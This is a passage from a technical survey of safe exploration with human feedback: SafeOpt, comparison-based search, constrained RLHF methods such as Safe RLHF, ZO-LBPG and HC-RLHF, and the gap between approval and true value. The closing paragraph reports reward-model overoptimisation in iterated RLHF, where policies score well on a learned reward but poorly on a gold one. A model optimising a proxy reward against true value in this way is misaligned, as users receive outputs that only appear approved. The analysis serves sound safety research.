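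A careful implementation can avoid some of this. The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the program can keep the highest lower bound found so far for each setting, as SafeOpt does. Setting 3, which passed after 50 trials, then stays certified. The program can also calculate ε Σ|wᵢ| from the actual weights instead of using the formula with √t, which assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way. At setting 4.5, this adds about 0.26 to the width after 500 trials instead of 1.68. The lower bound is then 3.7, which is still too low but no longer falling. If the slope is known to be at most 2 points per step, the bound of 7.1 at setting 2 also certifies everything up to setting 3.5.

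None of these measures helps to choose ε. The phased method can do without it because its mistakes only add regret, and later episodes start from the settings that are left. A safe search needs an upper limit on ε before the first trial outside the seed, and trials at safe settings can't supply one, for the same reason they can't supply the norm. With a norm limit of 2, ε would have to be about 2 points to cover the earlier comfort curve that dips to 3 at setting 3. The enlarged bound would then protect the patient, but it wouldn't certify any setting from the ratings, because no setting's lower bound would reach 4 even after 500 trials.

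Bogunovic and Krause note that, with kernels like this one, a function with a large enough norm can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen ε. A cautious user can therefore assume a small ε and a large B, or the reverse, but either choice widens the intervals.

### Neural-network surrogates

Learned approval models are often neural networks, but the bounds so far apply to Gaussian processes and other kernel methods. Earlier theory for networks mostly treated them as approximately linear in their parameters, which is accurate for extremely wide networks. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, 2026) avoids that approximation for networks of ordinary width with smooth activation functions, such as tanh.

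The idea is to place all the functions that the network can represent inside the RKHS of a standard kernel, such as a Matérn kernel. Training starts from random parameters, and a penalty discourages the network from moving far from that starting point. Oliveira proved that with high probability, the trained network's error at every option and every time is at most

2βₜ σₜ(x)

where σₜ(x) is the standard deviation that a Gaussian process with the standard kernel would have after the same trials. The network makes the predictions, and the Gaussian process supplies the margin of error.

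Oliveira used this to bound the regret of an algorithm that trains a new network from random starting weights before each trial and tries the option the network rates highest. The random weights make the algorithm explore. For a finite list of options with a single best one, the bound on cumulative regret after T trials grows like √T times a power of log T. In a small demonstration with 41 options, 300 trials and ten runs, the algorithm kept returning to the best option in most runs, but in some it tried that option rarely or never.

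A safe search could in principle subtract 2βₜσₜ(x) from the network's prediction and certify any point where the result stays above the threshold. But Oliveira doesn't include a safety constraint, and the assumptions would be hard to check if one were added. The real function has to equal the network's output for some choice of parameters, which leaves no allowance for a model error ε. The multiplier depends on how far the random starting point is from those unknown parameters, which is as hard to know as the RKHS norm. The theorem also assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest possible loss, which ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee.

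## What changes when the data are human comparisons?

The guarantees so far assume that each trial returns a number, such as a comfort rating of 7. Many systems that learn from people collect choices between two options instead. The Bradley–Terry model predicts these choices from differences in utility, which is approval on the model's own scale. Differences are enough to find the best setting on the dial, but not to determine whether any setting meets an absolute threshold.

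### Same comparisons, different safe settings

Suppose the safety threshold is a utility of 4, and the device could be attached to either of two patients:

| Setting | Utility for patient A | Safe for A? | Utility for patient B | Safe for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | yes | 6 | yes |
| 4 | 7 | yes | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | yes | 3 | no |
| 7 | 4.5 | yes | 2.5 | no |

B's utility is 2 points lower at every setting, so the model predicts the same answers from both patients. Each prefers setting 2 to setting 4 with probability 73%, setting 4 to setting 5 with probability 88%, and setting 2 to setting 5 with probability 95%. A million comparisons would give the device no evidence about which patient it has. A Gaussian process would still assign a level to each setting, but that level would come from the starting guess, not the patient.

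A safe seed helps a little. If a clinician knows that setting 4 is safe, comparisons can identify settings with higher utility, which are also safe. They can't certify anything worse than setting 4, because setting 4 is safe for both patients and setting 5 is safe only for A. To certify setting 5, which is 2 points worse, the clinician would also have to know that setting 4 clears the threshold by at least 2 points of utility. A margin in comfort points doesn't translate directly, because a patient who answers carelessly will appear to have small differences in utility even between settings that feel very different.

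*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) makes the same argument about language models. There, the unknown constant can differ for every prompt because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. A minimum average reward therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point for each prompt. A requirement relative to an existing model, such as "on average no worse than the current one", avoids this problem because the constants cancel, but it doesn't ensure safety if the existing model is harmful.

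To add safety, a designer can therefore ask people a second kind of question or measure safety against a trusted baseline.

### Finding the best option without ratings

Comparisons work surprisingly well for the search itself. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option can be of the same order as the number of numerical ratings needed.

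Their surrogate works with pairs. If k is the kernel for single options, the covariance between the difference u(x) − u(x′) and the difference u(z) − u(z′) is

k(x, z) + k(x′, z′) − k(x, z′) − k(x′, z)

Before any data, the stimulator's kernel gives the difference between settings 2 and 3 a standard deviation of 0.97, and the difference between settings 2 and 9 a standard deviation of 2.83. Because the answers are choices, the prediction no longer has a simple formula. The program instead finds the function that makes the observed choices most likely, with a penalty on its RKHS norm.

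The MR-LPF algorithm works in rounds of increasing length and starts each one with no data, like Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling. With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, the first three rounds have 100, 1,000 and about 3,160 comparisons. Within a round, it always selects the pair whose difference is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it drops every option that is clearly worse than some other option, meaning that the upper bound on its chance of beating that option is below 50%.

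Because the choice of pairs within a round doesn't depend on the answers, the confidence bounds can be narrower than in earlier methods. The rounds also address a problem specific to comparisons, which is that lopsided ones provide very little information. If the patient prefers setting 2 to setting 9 in practically every comparison, another such answer reveals almost nothing about the size of the difference. Earlier regret bounds include a factor κ² to account for this, and Kayal and colleagues calculate that κ exceeds 22,000 if utilities can range from −5 to 5. MR-LPF soon discards the clearly worse options, so most of its comparisons are close, and κ drops out of the leading term of its regret bound.

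Kayal and colleagues define the regret of a comparison as

½ (P(x* preferred to x) + P(x* preferred to x′) − 1)

which is the average amount by which the best option's chance of winning exceeds 50%. If the best setting would beat the two options with probabilities of 73% and 88%, the regret is 0.305. The total over T comparisons grows like √(γ_T T), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like γ_T√T, which for rough functions says nothing about whether average regret falls.

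With the squared-exponential kernel, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find an option that loses to the best one with probability at most 50% + ε. The number of numerical ratings needed is of the same order, though the constants may differ a lot. For Matérn kernels, the result also matches a known lower limit for numerical ratings. Kayal and colleagues present this match as informal because the lower limit assumes normally distributed noise, and the Bradley–Terry model implies a different kind.

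The theorem assumes that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, that the kernel is right and that the utility's norm is at most a known constant B. In simulations and on a set of 275 restaurants with users' star ratings, MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB, the algorithm behind the earlier bound.

MR-LPF has no safety rule. On the stimulator, the most uncertain pair at the start is the one farthest apart, so its first comparison would be between settings 0 and 10.

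### Measuring safety separately

StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't use comparisons to decide what is safe. It has one surrogate for utility and another for each safety function. In the first stage, it expands the safe set as SafeOpt does but ignores utility, always trying the possible expander with the widest interval. In the second stage, it looks for the best option inside the safe set, using GP-UCB if utility is numerical and a comparison-based algorithm otherwise. In the comparison version, the patient says whether the latest setting was better than the previous one, while the safety surrogates still receive numerical measurements. Sui and colleagues state that the safety guarantee requires these numerical measurements.

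With this separation, the two quantities can have completely different scales, and a clinician can spend the first weeks asking only about discomfort. In simulations with 30 combinations of functions and ten seeds each, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner. As with SafeOpt, safety doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses among certified options. The theorem about finding the best option covers only GP-UCB with numerical feedback, so it doesn't apply to the version for comparisons.

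That version chose the electrode patterns in the ten-week trial with a tetraplegic patient. For each pattern, the researchers then exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region. After about 400, the patient clearly gripped better with its patterns than with the physicians' best choice. The method assumes that a patient's condition and response to stimulation stay the same, which is questionable during ten weeks of rehabilitation. If the patient recovered some strength, part of the improvement could be due to the recovery.

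People can also supply numerical safety measurements directly. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) consider problems where the objective is easy to compute but the constraint depends on human preference. For example, a manufacturer knows how many calories a biscuit recipe has but has to ask customers whether they like it. Despite the word "preference" in the title, each trial returns a noisy number for the constraint rather than a comparison between options, so the problem of the unknown constant doesn't arise.

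Their algorithm, ACOL, keeps confidence bounds on the constraint value of every option. It tests options that could turn out to be allowed or not, and that would be better than the best option already known to be allowed. It stops when no such options are left. The number of trials it needs depends mainly on how close these options are to the limit. An option half as far from the limit takes about four times as many trials to classify.

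ACOL may try forbidden options while it is learning, and only its final recommendation has to satisfy the constraint. Lindner and colleagues have simulators in mind, where a bad trial hurts nobody. Their driving simulation also gives a reason to learn a constraint instead of a penalty. They taught a controller to keep its speed and stay away from other cars, then blocked the road with three vehicles. The car stopped when closeness was a constraint, but when closeness was a penalty it tried to squeeze through, because keeping its speed outweighed the penalty.

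### Safety labels

Asking whether a setting is acceptable is simpler than asking for a number, and the answers can fix the missing constant. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, collect comparisons of how well a robot performs and also ask the user to label each trial "safe" or "unsafe". Both kinds of answer inform the same utility function r. The chance of a "safe" label is

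P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − h)/c))

where h is the threshold and c is how noisy the labels are.

With c = 1, patient A would call setting 4 safe 95% of the time and patient B 73% of the time. Since the constant is the same for every setting, the device can learn which patient it has from labels at setting 4 alone, without trying setting 5. This depends on knowing c, because if a patient calls setting 4 safe 73% of the time, the setting's utility is 1 point above the threshold when c is 1 but 3 points above when c is 3. Cosner and colleagues fix h, c and the noise in the comparisons beforehand.

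Their algorithm, SA-LineCoSpar, considers only options for which

mean + λ · standard deviation > h

With a positive λ, an uncertain option passes more easily. In the example with two ratings, the prediction at setting 8 was 5.1 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so with a threshold of 4, that setting passes if λ is 0.5 and fails if λ is −1. In simulations, lower values of λ led to fewer unsafe trials and only slightly slower learning. But even a strongly negative λ gives no guarantee like SafeOpt's, because the method doesn't ensure that the interval contains the real utility. The method also draws its first few trials at random from the whole range instead of starting from a safe seed.

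Cosner and colleagues call the method "safety-aware" to distinguish it from safe exploration. They used it to tune the controller of a four-legged robot, where an "unsafe" label means undesirable rather than catastrophic. The robot's controller has a separate layer for physical safety, which the stimulator lacks.

### Crash reports

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) describes a program, CrashPBO, that turns reports of failure into more comparisons. When a user reports a crash, CrashPBO records that the crashed setting lost to every setting that has worked so far. It also records each later success as a win over every earlier crash. Ten successes and three crashes thus produce 30 extra comparisons, which lower the predicted utility around the crashes. A "crash" can be anything the user strongly dislikes, as long as the robot can recover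 from it.

This ranks the crashed settings below the successful ones but doesn't set a threshold. If settings 2, 3 and 4 worked and setting 7 crashed, the data are equally consistent with setting 5 working and with it crashing. CrashPBO also learns about a dangerous region only by crashing in it, and Menn and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

In simulations where about half of all settings crashed, the reports reduced the crash rate from 0.30 to 0.11 per trial when the program compared each new setting with the best one so far. This is the 63% reduction given in the paper's abstract. When both settings in a comparison were new, the rate fell by only a third, from 0.18 to 0.12. Performance improved slightly in both cases.

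SafeOpt, one of the methods compared with CrashPBO, used the usual multiplier of 2 and had direct access to the numerical values. On functions that matched its model, it rarely crashed but found no better settings than random search. On standard test functions that didn't match, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. A method with no safety guarantee can therefore do better than one whose guarantee rests on false assumptions, at least where crashes are tolerable enough to learn from.

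The tests on real robots were small. When one person tuned a pendulum's swing-up, 4 of 20 attempts failed when crash reports were used, 8 of 20 when they weren't, and 9 of 20 when the settings were random. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Three other people each tuned a quadcopter's backflip over 15 trials, with two or three crashes each, and ended up with visibly different flips that suited their tastes.

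### Staying close to a baseline

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, avoid absolute levels altogether. They have in mind a system that replaces an existing one, such as a search engine that shows a user two results and learns from the choice. In each round, the existing system supplies a trusted baseline option b. The score of an option is the chance that it would beat the best option available in that round:

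s(x) = P(x preferred to x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(x*) − u(x)))

The best option itself has a score of one half. Adding a constant to every utility leaves all the scores unchanged. If the learner shows options xᵢ and yᵢ in round i, the constraint is

Σᵢ max{s(xᵢ), s(yᵢ)} ≥ (1 − α) Σᵢ s(bᵢ), with both sums from 1 to t, for every t

At every point in the run, the total score of the better option in each pair must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total. The learner observes only which option won each comparison, so it has to bound the scores from those results. It does need the baseline's scores, or at least upper and lower limits on them.

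This constraint protects less than the word "safe" suggests. Only the better option in each pair counts, so a pair that contains the baseline always passes, however bad the other option is. That is reasonable for two search results, because the user can ignore the bad one, but a patient has to experience both settings. Good rounds can also offset bad ones. Suppose the baseline is half a point worse than the best option, so its score is 0.38, and α is 0.05. After 100 rounds that include the best option, the constraint would allow 39 rounds in a row in which both options are terrible.

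Deb and colleagues proved that a test used for bandits with numerical rewards can fail badly with comparisons, even if the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. The test compares a lower bound on the learner's total reward with the baseline's total. Each comparison provides information about the difference between two options' utilities, but the total depends on their sum. If all the options share a component of utility, it cancels in every comparison, and the bound on the total stays loose however long the learner runs. The learner can then keep choosing the baseline and accumulating regret at a constant rate.

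Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, uses bounds on differences instead. It first discards every option that is clearly worse than another, then proposes the most uncertain pair among the rest. If the pair's average utility is at most g below the best option's, the better option in the pair scores at least ½ − g/4. The algorithm keeps a running total of its certified surplus score and shows the pair only if the total would stay at or above zero. Otherwise it shows the baseline.

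When the learner is too uncertain to do anything but show the baseline, comparing the baseline with itself would produce a random answer and teach the learner nothing. MaxInP-BC therefore pairs the baseline with the remaining option it can learn the most from. Deb and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the constraint holds at every round and the number of fallbacks stays below a fixed limit, so the added regret doesn't grow with the length of the run. A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, does the same for more general utility functions.

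The simulations ran MaxInP-BC for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems, with α = 0.05. The safety ratio is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, and must stay at or above 0.95. Without the constraint, the mean ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. With the constraint, it never fell below 0.991, and regret was 1.39 times as high. Always showing the baseline would have led to 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC. For general utilities, the increase in regret was larger. BTIGW-BC kept the mean ratio at 1.014 or above, with 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart.

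These figures are averages over the 50 problems, so the ratio in a single run may have been lower. The confidence bounds were also far narrower than the proved ones. Deb and colleagues tuned the multiplier on separate simulated problems, and for MaxInP-BC they used 0.05 times the value in the theorem. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover the tuned versions.

### Average safety in language models

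The largest use of human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. The optimizer here chooses a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues split the raters' task in two. They used comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model and separate judgements of harmfulness to train a cost model c.

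The cost model needs more than comparisons, for the reason already given. Raters therefore also label each response safe or unsafe. If response y is more harmful than response z, the training loss for that pair, as written out in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), is

−ln σ(c(y) − c(z)) − ln σ(q_y c(y)) − ln σ(q_z c(z)), with σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

where q is 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Adding 2 to every cost leaves the first term unchanged but alters the other two, which push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

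Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that every response should be harmless. Because this is hard to ensure, they limit the average cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this limit an "expected safety constraint", which it distinguishes from the safety of a single response. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the policy satisfies the constraint.

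During training, a multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, so the policy may exceed the limit for a while before the multiplier has risen enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this approach also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee.

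Latham and Moharrami prove guarantees for the offline version, where the program learns from a fixed set of comparisons and tries nothing new on people. They bound how far the learned policy can violate its constraint, with high probability, and describe a more cautious variant with certified compliance. The constraint is again an average over prompts and responses, and they state that it doesn't cover individual responses or a different mix of prompts. They also assume that the true rewards are linear in known features. If the rewards aren't linear, the resulting error may remain no matter how many comparisons people provide.

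An average cost is also hard to learn from comparisons and labels, because a model can predict every answer correctly and still get the average wrong. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that costs often have a heavy tail, because one accident leads to others. Suppose nine out of ten runs of a robot have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 20, so the average is 1.1 and the policy is unsafe. A learned model that gives the bad run a cost of 8 ranks and labels all the runs correctly, but its average is −0.1, so the policy passes. Comparisons would hardly ever expose the mistake, because under the Bradley–Terry model a cost difference of 9 already means that people choose the safer run about 8,100 times for each time they choose the other.

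As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose changing the training loss so that unsafe runs have to exceed zero by a margin δ. They proved that this gives the learned costs a heavier tail, and in their experiments it led to safer policies. But the designer chooses the size of the margin, and the proof doesn't ensure that the tail becomes heavy enough. In the example, the learned cost would have to rise from 8 to above 9 before the policy failed.

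### Keeping every policy safe during training

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement. Every policy the program runs during training must satisfy the constraints, including the slightly altered policies it runs only to find out which way to adjust the policy. This requirement has the same form as hard safety for the stimulator, with a policy in place of a setting.

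Their method, ZO-LBPG, does without a learned approval model. Let V(θ) be the average helpfulness of the policy with parameters θ, and let mᵢ(θ) be its safety margin on constraint i, which is its average harmlessness minus the required level. The program tries to maximize

V(θ) + η Σᵢ ln mᵢ(θ)

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. The direction of steepest increase is

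∇V(θ) + η Σᵢ ∇mᵢ(θ) / mᵢ(θ)

With η = 0.1, the pull away from a constraint has a weight of 0.2 when the margin is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.01. The closer the policy gets to a constraint, the more this pull determines its next step.

None of these quantities is directly observable, so the program begins each update by sampling responses from the current policy and asking many raters whether each one is acceptable. It converts the share of positive answers into a margin by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula, so 50% becomes a margin of 0 and 73% a margin of 1. It then averages the margins over the responses and subtracts an allowance for error to get a lower bound. Because the update uses this lower bound, it pushes the policy away from the limit more strongly than it would with the true margin.

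To estimate the slopes, the program shifts the parameters slightly in many random directions and generates a response with each altered policy. Raters compare it with the original policy's response for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both policies use the same random numbers, so the two responses are identical until the policies first pick different words, which removes much of the noise. (This method of estimating slopes from the results of small shifts is what "zeroth-order" refers to.)

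Finally, the program limits its step size so that no margin can shrink by more than half in one update. The barrier keeps repeated halving from bringing a margin arbitrarily close to zero. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every margin of every main policy stays at or above a fixed floor cη throughout the run, and every margin of every altered policy stays at or above cη/2. Under further conditions, the policy also converges to nearly the best one that satisfies the constraints.

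The floor can be extremely low because the constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. With η = 0.1 and the most favourable values the theorem allows, the floor is about 0.008 for one constraint and about a millionth for three. The program has to ask a very large number of questions to estimate margins accurately enough to stay above the floor. The leading term in the number of human answers grows like 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted loss in helpfulness, so halving ε multiplies that term by 256.

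The proof also requires a starting policy that satisfies every constraint by a known margin, known bounds on how fast the averages can change, and, near the boundary of any constraint, a direction that improves all the endangered margins at once. Its assumptions about the raters are just as important. The probability of each answer must depend only on the true difference in helpfulness or harmlessness or, for the question about acceptability, on how far the response is from the required level, through a formula available to the program. The raters' independent errors then average out, but if all the raters are too lenient by the same amount, every estimated margin is too high by that amount and the guarantee applies to their more lenient standard.

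Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to a policy's average over its responses, not to each response. It is stricter than Safe RLHF's guarantee because the average must be acceptable at every step of training, but the policy with nine harmless responses in ten and one very harmful one could still satisfy it. On the stimulator, a typical policy of this kind would have some chance of choosing each setting on the dial, including the painful ones.

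Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a method that, like Safe RLHF, adjusts multipliers during training. In a small artificial problem with three constraints, between 67% and 69% of the other method's policies broke at least one constraint, depending on the noise. None of ZO-LBPG's policies did, and every altered policy satisfied the constraints by at least 0.048, but ZO-LBPG's final reward was lower.

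This test can't have used the proved error allowances. The theorem's formula would make the allowance for the margins more than 1,000 points even in the version with less noise, whereas the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. With an allowance that large, every lower bound would be negative and the method couldn't take a step. The results are therefore evidence for a less cautious version of the algorithm than the one the theorem covers, as with SafeOpt and its multiplier of 2.

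They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, but adjusted only eight numbers in an added component. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the smallest estimated margin for any of its main policies across three runs was 0.025. The rival method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had negative margins, as low as −0.51. Training for helpfulness alone lowered the margin to about −0.9.

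No people took part in either experiment. In the language-model test, the program sampled the raters' answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, using scores from the reward and cost models of Safe RLHF. The assumptions about the raters were therefore guaranteed to hold. With 256 simulated raters for every question, each run of 300 updates used about 157 million answers.

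## Do the guarantees carry over from approval to true value?

Ratings and comparisons are evidence about approval, so any guarantee built on them is about approval, but a patient needs a guarantee about true value. Whether a guarantee carries over depends on which parts of the search rely on approval and on how large the judgement error, the gap between approval and true value, can be. In this table, e is a limit on that error, in either direction, at every option the search can reach.

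| Role of approval | Are the trials safe in true value? | Regret in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Approval sets the objective, and an independent measurement sets the constraint | Yes, however large the judgement error is | Up to 2e more per trial |
| Approval sets the constraint, and e is known | Yes, if the threshold rises by at least e | Up to 2e more per trial, within a smaller set of options |
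| Approval sets the constraint, and nobody knows a limit e | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A "yes" means that the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the usual assumptions about the kernel, the norm and the noise are met.

### Two short proofs

For safety, suppose the device certifies a setting only when the lower confidence bound on its approval is at least h + e. If the bounds are correct, then

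v(x) ≥ a(x) − e ≥ lowₜ(x) − e ≥ h

The first step uses the limit on the judgement error, the second uses the confidence bound, and the third is the certification rule. The chance of a violation anywhere in the run is still at most δ, because e is a fixed limit and adds no randomness.

For regret, let x_v be the option with the highest true value and x_a the option with the highest approval, both from the same set. Then for any trial xₜ,

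v(x_v) − v(xₜ) ≤ (a(x_v) + e) − (a(xₜ) − e) ≤ a(x_a) − a(xₜ) + 2e

Adding this up over T trials gives

regret in true value ≤ regret in approval + 2eT

Bogunovic and Krause use the same algebra for a surrogate's approximation error. If two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their regrets differ by at most 2εT. The regret term for judgement error doesn't gain the extra factor of √γ_T that the term for approximation error can, because the surrogate is fitted to approval and judgement error doesn't affect that fit.

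If e = 0.5, a setting with a certified approval of 4.2 passes the original threshold of 4 but may be worth only 3.7. The bound on average regret also rises by 1 point, so it never falls below 1 however many trials are run. For GP-UCB on the stimulator, the bound rises from about 5 points in approval to 6 in true value over a thousand trials, and from about 1 to 2 over a hundred thousand.

Better algorithms can't remove this loss. Suppose two patients both give settings 3 and 5 an average rating of 7. For one patient, setting 3 is really worth 7.5 and setting 5 is worth 6.5, and for the other these values are swapped. A device that always uses setting 5 loses one point per trial with the first patient. A device that alternates between the settings loses an average of half a point per trial with either patient. No device that learns only from ratings can guarantee an average loss below e per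 trial, even with two settings and unlimited data.

A constant error affects the two guarantees differently. If a patient overrates every setting by 2 points, the ranking is still right and regret doesn't change, but a setting with an approval of 5 is worth only 3 and breaks the safety rule. Underrating doesn't harm safety, though it makes the search more cautious. So the safety margin has to cover only the largest overestimate, while the loss in the regret bound depends on how much the error varies between options.

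This helps when people compare options, since comparisons leave a constant undetermined anyway. Kayal and colleagues proved a regret bound for comparisons, with regret measured in probability of winning. If utilities span at most 10 units, the average utility lost on the two options shown is at most 20 times that regret, so the approval term per trial still goes to zero. The remaining term is 2e, where true value is expressed in the same units as utility and the constant is chosen to make e as small as possible.

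### What the margin costs

In the earlier SafeOpt example, the lower bound at setting 2 was 6, and comfort could change by at most 2 points per step of the dial. With a threshold of 4, every setting within (6 − 4)/2 = 1 step of setting 2 was certified as safe. Raising the threshold to 4.5 reduces that distance to (6 − 4.5)/2 = 0.75. On a dial with half-steps, the device may still use 1.5, 2 and 2.5, but it can no longer use 1 or 3, and 3 is the setting it would have tried next.

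The seed options also need a larger safety margin. SafeOpt assumes that each of them meets the threshold, which is now an approval of 4.5. Approval may be half a point lower than true value, so if a clinician knows only a lower bound on a setting's true value, that bound must be at least 5 for the setting to be in the seed.

A margin of half a point can reduce the value the search reaches by far more than half a point. Suppose approval is 7 near the seed, holds steady at 5.3 from setting 4 to setting 5, and then climbs to 8.5 at setting 9. Without the margin, a precise enough search can cross the flat stretch, because approval of 5.3 at one setting guarantees at least 5.3 − 1 = 4.3 at the next. With the margin, the search needs a guarantee of at least 4.5, so it stops at setting 4, and the reachable optimum falls from 8.5 to 7.

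This is why both regrets have to refer to the same set of options. The proof uses a(x_v) ≤ a(x_a), which holds only if x_v is in the set where x_a has the highest approval. Suppose the patient's ratings are perfectly accurate. The search settles on the setting worth 7 and has no regret in approval within its reachable set, but compared with setting 9 it loses 1.5 points per trial. That is more than the 1 point the transfer bound allows, even though there is no judgement error.

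The margin can vary by setting. If e(x) is the limit at setting x, the rule lowₜ(x) − e(x) ≥ h is just as safe, and the extra regret of a trial is at most e(x_v) + e(xₜ). A clinic with years of follow-up data on low amplitudes might justify a margin of 0.3 at low amplitudes and 2 at high ones.

### When safety has its own measurement

As with SafeOpt-MC, a limit on a separately measured quantity, such as muscle spasms, holds no matter how badly the patient misjudges the settings. The set of allowed settings also depends on neither approval nor true value, so it is the same for both and the regret result applies directly.

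The measurement has to detect the harm, as the drone crash showed, and be independent of the judgements it is meant to check. In the tremor study, the classifier was trained on neurologists' ratings, so its scores could reproduce the neurologists' consistent errors.

The safety constraint in that study was the patient's own rating of side effects, so the study belongs in the second row of the table. If patients can underreport side effects by up to 1 point, the rating has to stay below 2 to keep the actual side effects below the intended limit of 3.

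### A certificate for a learned constraint

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, shows what a certificate covers when the constraint comes from a model of human judgements. The program sets aside some prompts, trains a language model on the rest under a deliberately strict cost limit, and then runs a safety test. It scores the trained model's responses to the reserved prompts with a learned cost model and computes

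mean cost + t · (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t distribution. If the result is at most 0, the program releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

With 4,000 responses, a mean cost of −0.1, a standard deviation of 2 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about −0.06, so the model passes. The theorem guarantees that the probability of releasing an unsafe model is at most δ, where "unsafe" means that the cost model's average output is above the limit. Under that definition, each test score is an unbiased estimate. If the cost model understates the harm of these responses by 0.2 on average, the true average is about +0.1 and the test has certified a harmful model.

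The zero point is even less reliable, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the extra terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 1 to every cost would fit the data equally well but turn the pass into a failure.

In 30 trials with a small language model, HC-RLHF never released an unsafe model, but safety was measured with the same cost model that HC-RLHF uses. The trials therefore test the statistical inference from the reserved prompts and provide little evidence about actual harm. In a separate check on 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This is some evidence that the method helps, but comparing two models can't show that either meets an absolute standard.

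A margin would repair the certificate if someone could justify its size. This constraint is on an average, so the margin has to cover only the average error on the trained model's own responses. That error may be quite different from the error on the responses that people originally judged.

### When nobody can limit the error

Suppose a device learns only from ratings, and its patient's ratings are accurate. Sooner or later the device tries a setting outside the seed. Without a limit on the judgement error, a second patient could give exactly the same ratings but be harmed by that setting without noticing. The device would receive the same data and make the same choice, so it can guarantee the safety of only the settings in the seed.

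Regret fares no better. The best setting could be one that both patients rate poorly, and more ratings would only confirm the low opinion.

A limit that holds over part of the dial is still useful. If outcome data support e = 0.5 up to setting 5 and there are none beyond it, the device can search up to 5 with the margin and stop there, however good the ratings look. But somebody has to supply the outcome data, because the device can't estimate e from its own trials if it never observes the true value in them.

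### Asking people or asking a model

All of this assumes that each trial goes to a person. Often it goes to a learned approval model instead. The optimizer's bounds then close in on the model's output, m(x), and its error has two parts:

m(x) − v(x) = (m(x) − a(x)) + (a(x) − v(x))

Both proofs still work with d + e in place of e, where d is an upper bound on the learned model's error at every option. With d = 2 and e = 0.5, the threshold rises to 6.5 and the regret bound allows a loss of 5 points per trial.

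In the first example, the Gaussian process was given ratings of 8 at setting 2 and 7 at setting 4, and it predicted 5.1 at setting 8, with a standard deviation of almost 2. Suppose an engineer saves only the curve of predictions and has SafeOpt query it as the approval model. A query at setting 8 returns 5.1 with no noise, and the new surrogate's interval there shrinks to almost nothing. The saved curve stays above 5 over the whole dial, so with a threshold of 4, SafeOpt can eventually certify every setting, even though the patient has rated only two, both of them comfortable.

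SafeOpt's bounds would be correct for the saved curve. Its standard deviation now measures uncertainty about the curve, and the engineer discarded the one that measured uncertainty about the patient. With live feedback, a trial at setting 8 would at least add the patient's opinion of that setting, and the bounds would move towards that opinion. A program can still use a fixed model to suggest promising settings, as long as it computes the safety bounds only from human ratings or an independent measurement.

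Language-model developers often use something in between. They train a policy against a fixed reward model, ask people to compare the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and start again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point got negative gold scores. After four rounds, the gold scores of such policies stayed positive, and the gap between the learned and gold scores had narrowed to a small one.

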